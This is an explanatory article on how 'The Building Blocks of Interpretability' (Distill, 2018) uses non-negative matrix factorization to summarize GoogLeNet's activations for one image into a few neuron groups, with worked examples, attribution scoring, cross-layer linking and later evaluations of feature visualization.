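# Neuron groups by non-negative matrix factorization in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability"

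## What problem were neuron groups meant to solve?

Neuron groups are a way of summarizing what happens inside an image classifier while it processes one picture. The classifier is a neural network, which computes more than a million intermediate numbers on the way from the pixels to an answer such as "Labrador retriever". Neuron groups condense the numbers from one stage of that computation into a handful of items that a person can look at one by one. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an interactive article that appeared in the online journal Distill on 6 March 2018. (The later Circuits articles in Distill use "neuron groups" for something else, a taxonomy of neurons that researchers drew up by hand.)

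Seven people wrote "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", among them Chris Olah, Shan Carter, Ian Johnson and Alexander Mordvintsev. The article builds on work from 2015, when Google researchers trying to see what neural networks respond to produced psychedelic pictures and released the code as DeepDream. That same year, Mordvintsev built the first demonstrations of the interfaces the article describes. Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added a way to estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. He also wrote most of the factorization code that computes the neuron groups and most of the code that scores their effect. Johnson built the flow diagram that links groups in one layer to groups in the next.

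Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explained the motive for the article in an announcement on Google's research blog. Their group's work from the previous year could show what individual neurons detect, but not how those neurons affect what the network does in practice. Other researchers had methods for studying that, but the two lines of work had developed separately, and specialists in user interfaces had not engaged deeply with either. The article proposed combining the existing methods. It added neuron groups because the combined interfaces turned out to show too much information.

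### From a photograph to a block of activations

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* demonstrates everything on one network, GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described the network in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They designed it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and it won the classification task. Many later papers, including *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), call the network InceptionV1.

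A photograph enters GoogLeNet as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer then turns the grid it receives into a new one. The working part of a layer is the channel: one feature detector, consisting of a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the grid in turn. At a given position the channel multiplies the numbers in the surrounding patch by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative result by zero. In symbols, for channel *c* at position (*x*, *y*):

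A(*x*, *y*, *c*) = max(0, constant of *c* + sum of weights of *c* × numbers in the patch around (*x*, *y*))

The function max(0, ·) is called ReLU, and the number A(*x*, *y*, *c*) is an activation, which measures how strongly channel *c* responds at position (*x*, *y*). Since the weights are the same at every position, a channel that detects floppy ears works in the top left corner as well as in the centre. Training adjusts the weights until the final labels are right, and detectors like this one form as a by-product, without anyone designing them.

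Most of GoogLeNet's 22 layers with weights are grouped into nine Inception modules, which are the "layers" that the interfaces display. From the first module to the last, the grid coarsens from 28 × 28 positions to 7 × 7, and the number of channels grows from 256 to 1,024. The channels also detect different things as the network gets deeper. Olah (2018), in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns, parts and finally whole objects.

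The most important module in the article is the sixth, called mixed4d. It runs four branches in parallel, with 112, 288, 64 and 64 channels, and combines their outputs into 528 channels on a grid of 14 × 14 positions. One photograph therefore produces 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 activations in this module alone. The article describes them as a "cube" with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. It defines a neuron as a single cell of the cube, which is one channel at one position. Many other papers use "neuron" for the whole channel, and the article sometimes does too.

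### Why this network

Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", an impression they had formed from long experience with the network and could not explain. Five years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested a similar claim on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They chose about 84 channels or comparable units from each network and showed crowd workers images that excite each unit strongly and images that excite it very little. The workers then picked which of two new photographs would excite the unit more, a task where guessing gives 50% correct. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and they did worse on the most recent designs.

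This supports the authors' choice less than it seems to. With real photographs, the workers got about 80% right for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. GoogLeNet did stand out a little with synthetic images, but researchers had developed the method for making those images mostly on GoogLeNet.

The scoring is also flawed. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the task for two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly exciting examples with moderately exciting ones that carried almost no information. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, because participants could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly exciting examples. The two networks swap ranks when their scores are measured from these baselines. GoogLeNet was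 not part of this control, so its baseline is unknown. Colin and colleagues also ran a better-calibrated test, again without GoogLeNet, and four recent general-purpose vision models were again harder to interpret than an older type of classifier of the same size. So newer networks have not become easier to interpret, and GoogLeNet is a favorable network for trying out an interface, but whether it is special remains open.

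### Pictures in place of index numbers

A person can't learn anything from a list of 103,488 activations. As Olah and Satyanarayan put it, the answer to which neurons fired is something like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which does not help even an expert. The first step is to find out what neuron 538 detects.

Feature visualization does this by making an image that excites the neuron strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, computes whether a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognizable. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still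 excite the neuron after such changes can build up.

Photographs that activate a neuron contain many things at once. An optimized image helps to separate what activates the neuron from what merely tends to appear alongside it, but it can also mislead. For one channel in the module mixed4a, the first optimized image suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Optimizing several images to differ from one another produced some without eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the channel supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were similar to dog fur.

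*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses these images in a "semantic dictionary", which pairs every activation with the feature visualization of its neuron and sorts the pairs from largest activation to smallest. A reader who points at the dog's ear in the photograph now sees a few small pictures in that order and can recognize "floppy ear", "dog snout" or "fur".

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses pictures without word labels to show what neurons detect, because words can't always capture it. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the length and droop of the ears they prefer and in what surrounds the ears, and a single label would erase these differences. Some detectors respond to things that look familiar but have no handy name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. Others might respond to patterns for which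 people have no concept.

A semantic dictionary shows what fired. Whether it mattered for the answer is a question for attribution, the estimate of how much a part of the network or its input contributed to an output. The usual way to display attribution is a saliency map, a heatmap over the photograph that marks the pixels with the greatest influence on the chosen class. Olah and colleagues found this unsatisfying. A pixel means little without its neighbours, its value changes with mere brightness or contrast, and it is a long way from an idea like "Labrador retriever". They moved attribution into the hidden layers, the ones between input and output, where it can answer a better question: did the floppy ear that the network detected at this spot raise the score for "Labrador retriever"? (Their estimate is a simple linear one, and they were open about the doubts surrounding all such methods.)

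### Three ways to cut the block

Both tools need something to apply to. The block of activations offers three obvious kinds of piece, and the article tries each.

One way to divide a layer's activations is by position. In mixed4d this gives 196 pieces, each holding all 528 activations at one position. A grid of optimized images, one for each piece, shows how the layer represents the photograph, and attribution gives each position one score. The cell over the Labrador retriever's ear may get a high score, but that score is the sum of the contributions of all 528 channels. Suppose the floppy-ear channel adds 2 points to the score for "Labrador retriever" and another channel at the same position subtracts 1.5. The cell then shows 0.5 and looks unimportant, although it contains the strongest evidence in the photograph.

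Splitting the activations by channel gives 528 pieces, each a map of where one detector fired across the image. The floppy-ear detector then has its own score, which shows that it counted towards "Labrador retriever". But the score is a sum over all 196 positions, so it doesn't record location. One of the article's example photographs shows a puppy next to a kitten, and the interface compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat". If a fur detector fires on both animals, its total score doesn't show which animal the evidence came from. The interface partly solves this by showing a heatmap of where a channel fired when the reader points at it, but this works for only one channel at a time. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" estimates that a reader would need hours to get through the long tail of channels with slight effects.

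The third option is to work with single neurons, without adding anything up. This loses no information and shows exactly what one wants to know, such as how much a floppy-ear detector at a particular position contributes to the label "Labrador retriever". But there are 103,488 such contributions for one layer and one photograph.

| Piece | Number in mixed4d | What the reader learns about the ear |
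|---|---|---|
| Position | 196 | This spot mattered, for reasons unknown |
| Channel | 528 | The floppy-ear detector mattered, somewhere |
| Single neuron | 103,488 | Detector and spot together, one entry among 103,488 |

### Explanations on a human scale

Olah and colleagues required an interface to be "human scale" as well as built from meaningful pieces, meaning that a person can take in what it shows without being overwhelmed. They judged even the few hundred channels of one layer too many to show a user. The requirement is informal, since the article sets no numerical limit and reports no experiment on how many items a reader can handle.

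A network's activity doesn't necessarily have a short summary. If all 103,488 activations varied independently, any small set of groups would lose most of what the layer computed. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" gives two reasons to expect a small set to lose less than that. Many channels or positions are highly correlated, so it makes more sense to treat them as one unit. Others show very little activity, so a high-level overview can ignore them.

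The floppy ears illustrate the first reason. A dog's ear may cover several neighbouring cells of the grid, and several of the near-duplicate ear detectors are likely to fire in each cell. One ear then produces perhaps a dozen or more large activations, which a person would want to see as one thing.

A later measurement from the same network supports the second reason. In *Curve detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues recorded how often one curve-detecting channel in the module mixed3b fires across ImageNet images. It was silent 89% of the time, and when it did fire, it mostly fired weakly. This is one of 480 channels in an early module, so it illustrates the point more than it proves it. But a detector for anything specific should behave this way, since most patches of most photographs do not contain what it detects.

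Single neurons might also be the wrong unit to study. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had earlier found a neuron in mixed4e that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A polysemantic neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, has a confusing entry in even a short semantic dictionary. They suggested looking at combinations of neurons, but admitted that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" among the endless possible combinations.

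*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* narrows that search by using the activations of one image to decide which neurons belong together. A group can include several channels and several positions at once, rather than following the edges of the block, so "floppy ear, here" becomes a single item on the screen. Any such grouping still loses information, as the authors acknowledged, but the designer can choose what to preserve. To find the groups, the authors used matrix factorization, which breaks a large table of numbers into a few simple parts, and chose a variant that allows no negative numbers.

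## How are one image's activations split into a few groups?

The first step is to flatten the block of activations into a table, the matrix A. Each of the 196 positions in mixed4d becomes a row and each of the 528 channels a column, so one row lists how strongly every channel responded at one spot in the photograph. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) note in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* that shuffling the rows has no effect on the factorization, so the method has no information about which positions are neighbours. If a group covers a connected patch such as an ear, that is because the activations there resemble one another.

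The user then chooses a number of groups, k, and a program searches for two smaller matrices without negative entries, H and W, whose product is as close to A as possible:

A ≈ HW, where H has 196 rows and k columns, and W has k rows and 528 columns

The program measures how close HW is to A by subtracting HW from A entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. It searches for the H and W that make this sum smallest.

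Every group has one column of H and one row of W. The column of H holds one weight per position. Folded back into a 14 × 14 grid, it becomes a map of where the group is active, which is the spatial factor. The row of W holds one weight per channel and is the channel factor: it says which channels the group combines, and in what proportion. A group's weight for a position times its weight for a channel is the group's share of that one activation. Adding up the shares of all k groups gives the approximation for position *p* and channel *c*:

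A(*p*, *c*) ≈ H(*p*, 1) × W(1, *c*) + … + H(*p*, k) × W(k, *c*)

(Collins and colleagues use the letters H and W in this way. Much of the literature swaps them.)

With six groups, the factorization replaces mixed4d's 103,488 activations with 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, about 4% as many. That is still far too many for a person to read, but the numbers make up six maps and six mixtures of channels, and an interface can turn each mixture into a picture.

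### A small example

Suppose a layer has only four positions and three channels, which detect floppy ears, fur and whiskers. The photograph shows a puppy next to a kitten. The middle columns of the table show the activations, and the last two show the position weights of two groups that reproduce the activations exactly.

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Whiskers | Weight of puppy group | Weight of kitten group |
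|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The puppy group has the channel factor (2, 1, 0), meaning two parts floppy ear to one part fur. The kitten group has (0, 1, 2), one part fur to two parts whiskers. At position 1 the puppy group has weight 2, and 2 × (2, 1, 0) = (4, 2, 0), which is the first row. At position 4, where the animals touch, both groups have weight 1, and (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2).

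The two groups share the fur channel and position 4, where the fur activation of 2 splits into 1 for the puppy and 1 for the kitten. Cutting the block by channel or by position could not make this split, and neither could ordinary clustering, which assigns each position to a single cluster.

Factoring saves no space in this example, because two groups need 2 × (4 + 3) = 14 numbers and the table had only 12 activations. It saves space only when the table is much larger than the number of groups.

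### How the program finds H and W

Finding both matrices at once is hard, but finding one is easy if the other is known. If W is fixed, finding each row of H is a fitting problem with non-negative weights, and any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one. The program can start with a guess for W, solve for H, then fix H and solve for W, and repeat these steps until the error barely falls.

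A popular shortcut takes a small step each time and skips the full solution. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed update rules that multiply each weight by a correction factor. For the weight of group *g* at position *p*, with both sums running over all channels, the rule is:

new H(*p*, *g*) = old H(*p*, *g*) × [sum of A(*p*, *c*) × W(*g*, *c*)] / [sum of (HW)(*p*, *c*) × W(*g*, *c*)]

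The numerator measures how well the true activations at this position match the group's channel factor, and the denominator measures the same for the current approximation. If the approximation contains too little of the group, the ratio is above 1 and the weight grows, while too much of the group makes the weight shrink.

If W is already right but position 1 of the example has weight 1 for the puppy group and 0 for the kitten group, the approximation there is (2, 1, 0). The correction factor for the puppy group is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 10 / 5 = 2, so its weight rises to 2, the correct value. A matching rule updates W. Both rules only multiply by non-negative numbers, so no weight can become negative, and Lee and Seung proved that the error never increases from step to step.

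Olah and colleagues' published code for neuron groups uses Lucid, their library for visualizing networks, which passes the flattened activations to an existing solver, scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.NMF*. By default, scikit-learn uses coordinate descent, which is related to the alternating method above but adjusts one weight at a time. The factorization takes little compute. With multiplicative updates on a graphics card, Collins and colleagues needed less than a millisecond per image for five groups.

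### Why the groups may only add

Principal component analysis (PCA), the best-known way to factorize a matrix, reproduces A with the smallest squared error possible for k components. But its components can have negative entries, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time.

PCA (in the form without centring that Collins and colleagues use for their comparison) also reproduces the puppy and kitten example exactly with two components, roughly (0.32, 0.55, 0.77) and (0.85, 0.18, −0.49). At position 1, on the puppy, the whisker channel is zero, but the component with the large whisker weight adds 1.84 to it and the other component subtracts 1.84. The sum is right, but anyone who looked at the components separately would find whiskers on the puppy. This can't happen with NMF, because no group can cancel what another adds, so each group has to account for something that is actually there.

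NMF needs a matrix without negative entries. GoogLeNet's activations meet this requirement because Szegedy and colleagues used ReLU in all its convolutions, but in many newer networks activations can be negative. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls classical NMF unsuitable for these networks and reports that most recent work uses a relaxed version, Semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the channel factors but not in the weights that combine them.

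Banning negative numbers loses some accuracy. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that the groups represent the activations less efficiently than unconstrained factors would, but says they "seem more independent and semantically meaningful". Olah and colleagues based this on their experience and did not report measuring it.

Five years later, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared NMF with PCA and clustering. They factorized the last layer of three image classifiers, using many images of one class at a time. On ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering, and the methods ranked in the same order on the other two networks. So NMF was only slightly less accurate than PCA. It was also much more stable. When Fel and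 colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, the instability score was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for clustering. These results make NMF look like a reasonable choice, although they don't measure whether the factors mean anything to a person, and the test pooled many images while neuron groups use one.

### How far the answer is determined

The number of groups is one of three things the mathematics leaves open. Lucid's function for neuron groups defaults to six. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses six for a photograph of a dog and a cat and five for one of flowers, and gives no rule for choosing. The choice matters more in NMF than in PCA because adding a group can change all the others, while adding a PCA component leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

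Collins and colleagues looked for the best number of factors, k, by comparing factors with object parts that people had outlined by hand. The best k was usually between 3 and 5. This partly reflects how the parts were outlined, because a larger k might split a leg into ankle and thigh, which nobody had outlined separately. There may be no correct k, and a larger one may just describe the image in finer detail.

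The program also can't guarantee the best fit for a given k. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The usual algorithms stop at a local optimum, where no small change reduces the error but a very different solution might fit better. Where they stop can depend on the starting guess. Running the factorization several times would help check whether the same groups come back, but the published code runs it once per photograph.

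More than one factorization may fit the activations perfectly. Suppose there are two positions and two channels, with activations (2, 1) at one position and (1, 2) at the other. The channel factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce these activations exactly, with each channel as its own group and both groups active at both positions. The channel factors (2, 1) and (1, 2) also reproduce them exactly, but each position is then its own group. Infinitely many other pairs, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3), also fit exactly.

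Such ambiguity is normal. According to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), NMF "is not essentially unique in general", where "essentially" means apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the groups, or doubling a group's channel factor while halving its position weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists "uniqueness guarantees" among the strengths of NMF, but these hold only under certain conditions. It is sufficient for every group to have a position where it alone is active and a channel that only it uses. The puppy and kitten example meets these conditions, so its factorization is essentially unique. The puppy group is alone at positions 1 and 2 and is the only one to use the floppy-ear channel, while the kitten group is alone at position 3 and is the only one to use the whiskers channel.

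Weaker conditions are also enough, but Fu and colleagues note that both H and W must contain some zeros for plain NMF to have a unique answer. In a simulation, they multiplied two random matrices and tried to recover one of them from the product. With three components, the mean squared error of the recovered matrix was about 0.00001 when 35% of the entries in both matrices were zero. It was about 0.008, several hundred times larger, when the other matrix had no zeros.

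GoogLeNet's activations probably help make the factorization unique. If a channel's activation is zero at some position, every group in an exact factorization must have zero weight either at that position or for that channel, since otherwise the groups would add up to a positive value. Channels that are inactive most of the time, like the curve detector in the previous section, therefore force many zeros. But six groups reproduce a real layer only approximately, and the theorems about exact factorizations don't show how unique an approximate one is. Olah and colleagues did not discuss this question.

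A low error shows that the groups summarize the activations well. It doesn't show that the later layers of the network treat each group as a unit, because incompatible sets of groups can fit the same activations with zero error, as in the example with two positions. *FACE* (2025) raises a related objection that methods that only minimize reconstruction error may produce factors that don't match how the model reaches its decisions. It changes the objective so that the factors also preserve the classifier's predictions.

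A network can have a low factorization error and still be inaccurate. Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, using between 25% and 100% of the training data, and then factorized its activations together with the test images. The network trained on the least data had the lowest accuracy, 83% against 95%, but also the lowest factorization error, because it had learned less and so left the factorization less to describe.

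### Activations, gradients or attributions

So far A has held activations, but a user could fill it with other numbers for the same positions and channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* considers three options, each suited to a different question.

Factorizing the activations prioritizes what the network detected. A large lawn behind the puppy would probably get its own group even if grass had no effect on the label "Labrador retriever", because leaving out many strong grass activations would make the error large.

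A gradient measures how fast the score for a class would change if an activation changed slightly. Factorizing gradients prioritizes detectors that would alter the network's behaviour, which can include detectors that are inactive in this photograph. For example, the whisker channel may have zero activation on the puppy but a large negative gradient there, because activating it would strongly lower the score for "Labrador retriever".

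Factorizing attributions prioritizes what caused the model's current answer. The groups would then leave out the lawn if it didn't affect that answer, and they would also leave out the silent whisker channel.

Olah and colleagues also allow for compromises between the three. For the groups they show, they factorized the activations, which is the easiest option. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so ordinary NMF can't factorize them without some preparation, though later researchers tried factorizing attributions in a game-playing agent. Because Olah and colleagues factorized activations, the boundaries of their groups depend on which neurons fired together, not on how those neurons affected the answer.

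### One image or many

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes a new set of groups for every photograph and says that reusing groups on another image would not be effective. The spatial factors don't carry over because a map of where the puppy sits is of no use for a picture of flowers. The channel factors could in principle be reused, but there are only six, all fitted to ears, snouts and fur, and none may suit a petal. So few groups can cover so much of the activity because the factorization is restricted to one image.

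The drawback is that groups from different photographs have no fixed relation to each other. The "floppy ear" groups in two pictures will combine somewhat different channels, so nobody can count how often "the" floppy-ear group occurs in a thousand pictures. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) calls an explanation local if it explains one example and global if it holds for many. In these terms, neuron groups are local. Olah and colleagues saw the appeal of directions that keep their meaning everywhere, especially for comparing images or models, and pointed to other researchers' work on finding them.

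*CRAFT* (2022) uses NMF to find factors shared across images. It averages each image crop's activations over all positions, factorizes the averages from many crops together and keeps the resulting channel factors fixed. For a new image, it only has to find the non-negative weights that best combine these factors, which is the easy half of the alternating procedure. Because averaging over positions discards location, the factors don't come with a map of where each one is active.

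Deep Feature Factorization, which Collins and colleagues introduced in June 2018, keeps the maps. It flattens each image's activations as for neuron groups, then stacks the tables into one matrix. Five images with 196 positions each would give a matrix of 980 rows. One factorization then produces a single set of channel factors for all the images, and each column of H folds back into five maps, one per image. If a factor is active on an elephant's head in one picture, the same factor should be active on the heads in the others, without anyone having to label anything beforehand.

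One example uses photographs of a gymnast on a beam, processed by the network VGG-19. With k = 1, the single factor covers most of her body. With k = 2, her midsection separates from her limbs, and with k = 3, the limbs divide into arms and legs. With k = 4, a factor for the beam appears. The leg factor covers her legs across the photographs even though their position changes, which is evidence that the network represents legs similarly across poses.

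The maps are rough. Collins and colleagues measured their overlap with hand-drawn outlines, which is the area covered by both divided by the area covered by either. For the whole gymnast at k = 1 the overlap was 43%, while an earlier method designed for outlining objects reached 94%. For the legs at k = 3 it was 33%. The scoring makes the factors look somewhat worse than they are, because the method turns a map into an outline by keeping roughly the strongest quarter of all positions, whatever the part's size. A part that fills a tenth of the pictures could then score at most about 40%, even if the map were centred on it perfectly.

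In June 2018, Collins and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously proposed applying NMF to the activations of a trained network. The Distill article had done so three months earlier, though for one image at a time. Collins and colleagues did not cite it, so they may well have had the idea independently. Saini and Papalexakis cited the article that same month, but they described its feature visualization and attribution and left out its factorization. They may have left it out partly because Olah and colleagues had explained their use of NMF mostly in footnotes.

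## How do groups get a picture, a score and links between layers, and what did they show?

Olah and colleagues published code that turns each group's channel weights into a picture and its position weights into a map. The code also scores the group for any class the user names.

The picture comes from feature visualization. The program searches for an image that produces a high weighted sum of all the channels' activations, with the channel factor as the weights, rather than a high activation in a single channel. The puppy group in the small example had the channel factor (2, 1, 0), so the program would search for an image with a high value of 2 × floppy ear + 1 × fur. Researchers call such a set of weights a direction because it works like an arrow in a space with one axis per channel. The photograph influences the picture only through these weights, so the picture may contain things that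 the photograph doesn't.

The map appears next to the photograph, on a black panel where each group's spatial factor has its own colour. When a reader points at a group's picture, the panel shows only that group, and the photograph goes dark wherever the group is inactive. The code orders the groups by where their maps peak, from left to right across the photograph, so a group's place in the row does not indicate its importance.

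### Scoring a group

The score estimates how much a group contributes to one class. It multiplies the group's share of every activation by the gradient of the class output and adds up the results:

score of group *g* = sum over all positions *p* and channels *c* of H(*p*, *g*) × W(*g*, *c*) × gradient(*p*, *c*)

The class output is the number that GoogLeNet computes for the class just before softmax, which turns all 1,000 outputs into probabilities. Suppose the gradient for "Labrador retriever" at position 1 of the small example were 0.5 for the floppy-ear channel and 0.1 for the fur channel. The puppy group's shares there are 4 and 2, so this position would add 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 to the group's score.

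Because the formula is a sum, the scores of all the groups plus the score of whatever the groups fail to reproduce equal the score of the whole layer. The code doesn't report this leftover. The factorization keeps the leftover activations small, but they can still have a sizeable score where the gradient is steep.

The gradients are noisy. GoogLeNet's pooling layers keep only the largest value in each patch, which produces checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Olah and colleagues smoothed these patterns out when they scored single positions, but their code for neuron groups uses the plain gradient. Summing over many positions probably cancels some of the noise.

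### The puppy and the kitten

The published example uses the photograph of a puppy and a kitten, the module mixed4d and six groups. The code printed these scores (the differences come from the unrounded values):

| Group, from left to right | "Labrador retriever" | "tiger cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
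| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Groups 1 and 2 strongly favour the dog, and groups 5 and 6 favour the cat. Group 6 does so mainly by lowering the score for "Labrador retriever", and adds less than a point to "tiger cat". Group 3 lowers both scores, the cat's more than the dog's, while group 4 raises both about equally.

Altogether the groups favour "Labrador retriever" by 4.54 points. This total does not show that groups 5 and 6 contribute 4.60 points against that label, or that the evidence for the cat lies further to the right than the strongest evidence for the dog.

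The pictures, not the numbers, show what each group detected. The numbers cover only two of the 1,000 classes, so group 1 might support "beagle" even more than "Labrador retriever". They are also extrapolations rather than measured effects. The 3.75 for group 1 is how much the output would fall if the group faded to zero and the output kept falling at its initial rate, but that rate can change along the way in a network with ReLU and pooling. For the same reason, nobody can convert the 4.54 points into odds of dog against cat.

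### Linking groups across layers

A single layer's groups show what the network detected at one stage. To show how later detections arise from earlier ones, Olah and colleagues wanted groups in an early layer that combine naturally into the groups of a later one. Factorizing each layer separately doesn't ensure this. For example, one early group might cover all the fur in the photograph, even though the puppy's fur contributes to a later group for the dog and the kitten's fur to a later group for the cat.

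Their solution starts from the later layer's groups and changes the table for the early layer before factorizing it:

1. For every activation in the early layer, the program estimates the attribution to each later group. The method is the same as for class scores, with the later group in place of the class.
2. It replaces each channel with several copies, one per later group, and divides the activation among the copies in proportion to the absolute value of the attributions. An activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 becomes 4 and 2. With six later groups, 528 channels would become 3,168 columns.
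3. It factorizes the wider table and then adds up the copies of each channel in the channel factors, which gives a factorization of the original table.

Suppose the fur channel has an activation of 3 on each animal. Both entries in the original table are then 3, and one group can reproduce them. If the puppy's fur contributes only to the dog group and the kitten's only to the cat group, the copies hold (3, 0) on the puppy and (0, 3) on the kitten. One group can no longer fit both, so the factorization tends to create two.

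A drawback of taking absolute values is that an activation that suppresses a later group counts as a link to it just as much as one that supports it. Olah and colleagues wrote that they were "not confident" this was the best way to define compatibility and would not be surprised if later work replaced it.

Johnson's Sankey diagram displays the result. In this type of chart, bands connect items, and a wider band means a larger flow. Here the items are the groups in successive layers, and the bands show the influence of earlier groups on later ones. A reader can trace a high-level group back to the lower-level groups that influenced it.

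### What the article demonstrated, and its authors' doubts

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* showed that a few pictures and maps can summarize a layer's response to one photograph, and that a diagram can connect these summaries across layers. Its authors believed that the groups were more meaningful than single channels or positions and made the network less tedious to understand. They did not test this with users or measure how accurate the scores and links were. The examples show that the method runs and gives sensible-looking output on a few photographs.

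Olah and colleagues called the interfaces "speculative" and raised two doubts about them. One was whether a neuron means the same thing in different images and whether its picture captures that meaning. They said they had checked many of GoogLeNet's neurons by looking at photographs that excite them to different degrees and by optimizing several different pictures for the same neuron. Many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning, but others were polysemantic, for instance responding to both cats and cars. An interface could show several pictures for such a neuron, or replace single neurons with combinations that separate the meanings. Olah and colleagues also argued that a detector can be useful without being flawless.

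Combining neurons into a group doesn't necessarily separate the meanings of a neuron that responds to several things. If a photograph contains a kitten and no car, the factorization can't distinguish a cat detector from a cat-and-car detector, because both fire on the kitten. The group may give the cat-and-car detector a large weight, and parts of a car could then appear in the group's picture.

The other doubt was about attribution, which may fail when inputs interact. For example, suppose f = xy and x = y = 1, so the output is 1. The gradient for x is y, which is 1, so activation times gradient gives x a credit of 1. y also gets 1, so the credits add up to twice the output. No division is obviously correct, because the credit seems to depend on which input changes first. If both start at zero and x rises first, the output stays at zero until y rises, so y seems to deserve all the credit,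 while the reverse order would favor x.

Olah and colleagues replied that the relationship between adjacent layers is simple and essentially linear, so attribution is reliable there. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attribution to the output is much more consistent from high-level features than from pixels. The links between adjacent layers in the flow diagram are therefore better supported than the scores for the puppy and the kitten, which depend on the second argument because three more modules lie between mixed4d and the output.

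### Later tests of the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the same kind of synthetic picture on the same network. Participants chose between two new photographs, a task Zimmermann and colleagues later adopted. In an experiment where 10 people saw nine strongly exciting and nine weakly exciting images, they answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with real photographs. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs.

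A neuron group comes with one picture, so the most relevant condition is from a second experiment, in which 23 participants saw a single strongly exciting image. Accuracy was 64% with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph. Colin and colleagues' objection to this task doesn't apply here, because there were no weakly exciting examples. However, the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range, which made the choice as easy as possible. Experts did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues left combinations of channels to future work, so the 64% is only a rough guide to groups. Unlike the participants, readers of a group also have a map that shows one real example of what activated it.

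Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether GoogLeNet processes the synthetic pictures the same way as photographs. They made pictures for its output units and compared the activations that these pictures and photographs cause in every layer. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, a synthetic picture of a class scored about 0 against photographs of that class. Its activations resembled theirs only in the last third.

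Geirhos and colleagues also built a network whose units get the wrong pictures. They added a small circuit that recognizes synthetic pictures and sends them along a different path, so that a unit for feathers could get a picture of a donut. The network's accuracy on photographs hardly changed, falling from 69.1% to 68.7%. GoogLeNet had no such circuit, but the experiment shows that a unit's picture can have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. This can happen because the picture shows where a function is highest, which reveals little about its values elsewhere unless the function is very simple. The same is true of a weighted sum of channels. The comparison of activations is weaker evidence about groups, because it used output units and not mixtures of channels in a middle layer. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature visualization to explore a network and not to confirm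 a hypothesis about it.

Some of the weakness comes from the older method of making pictures. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a newer method and compared it with others in a study with 58 participants, who matched pictures to words or photographs and described them in their own words. The new pictures were easier to understand, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which copy would activate a unit more. Their success depended on both the visualization method and the network. This study also used output units, and *Sparks of Explainability* suggests a parallel study on directions that combine many neurons.

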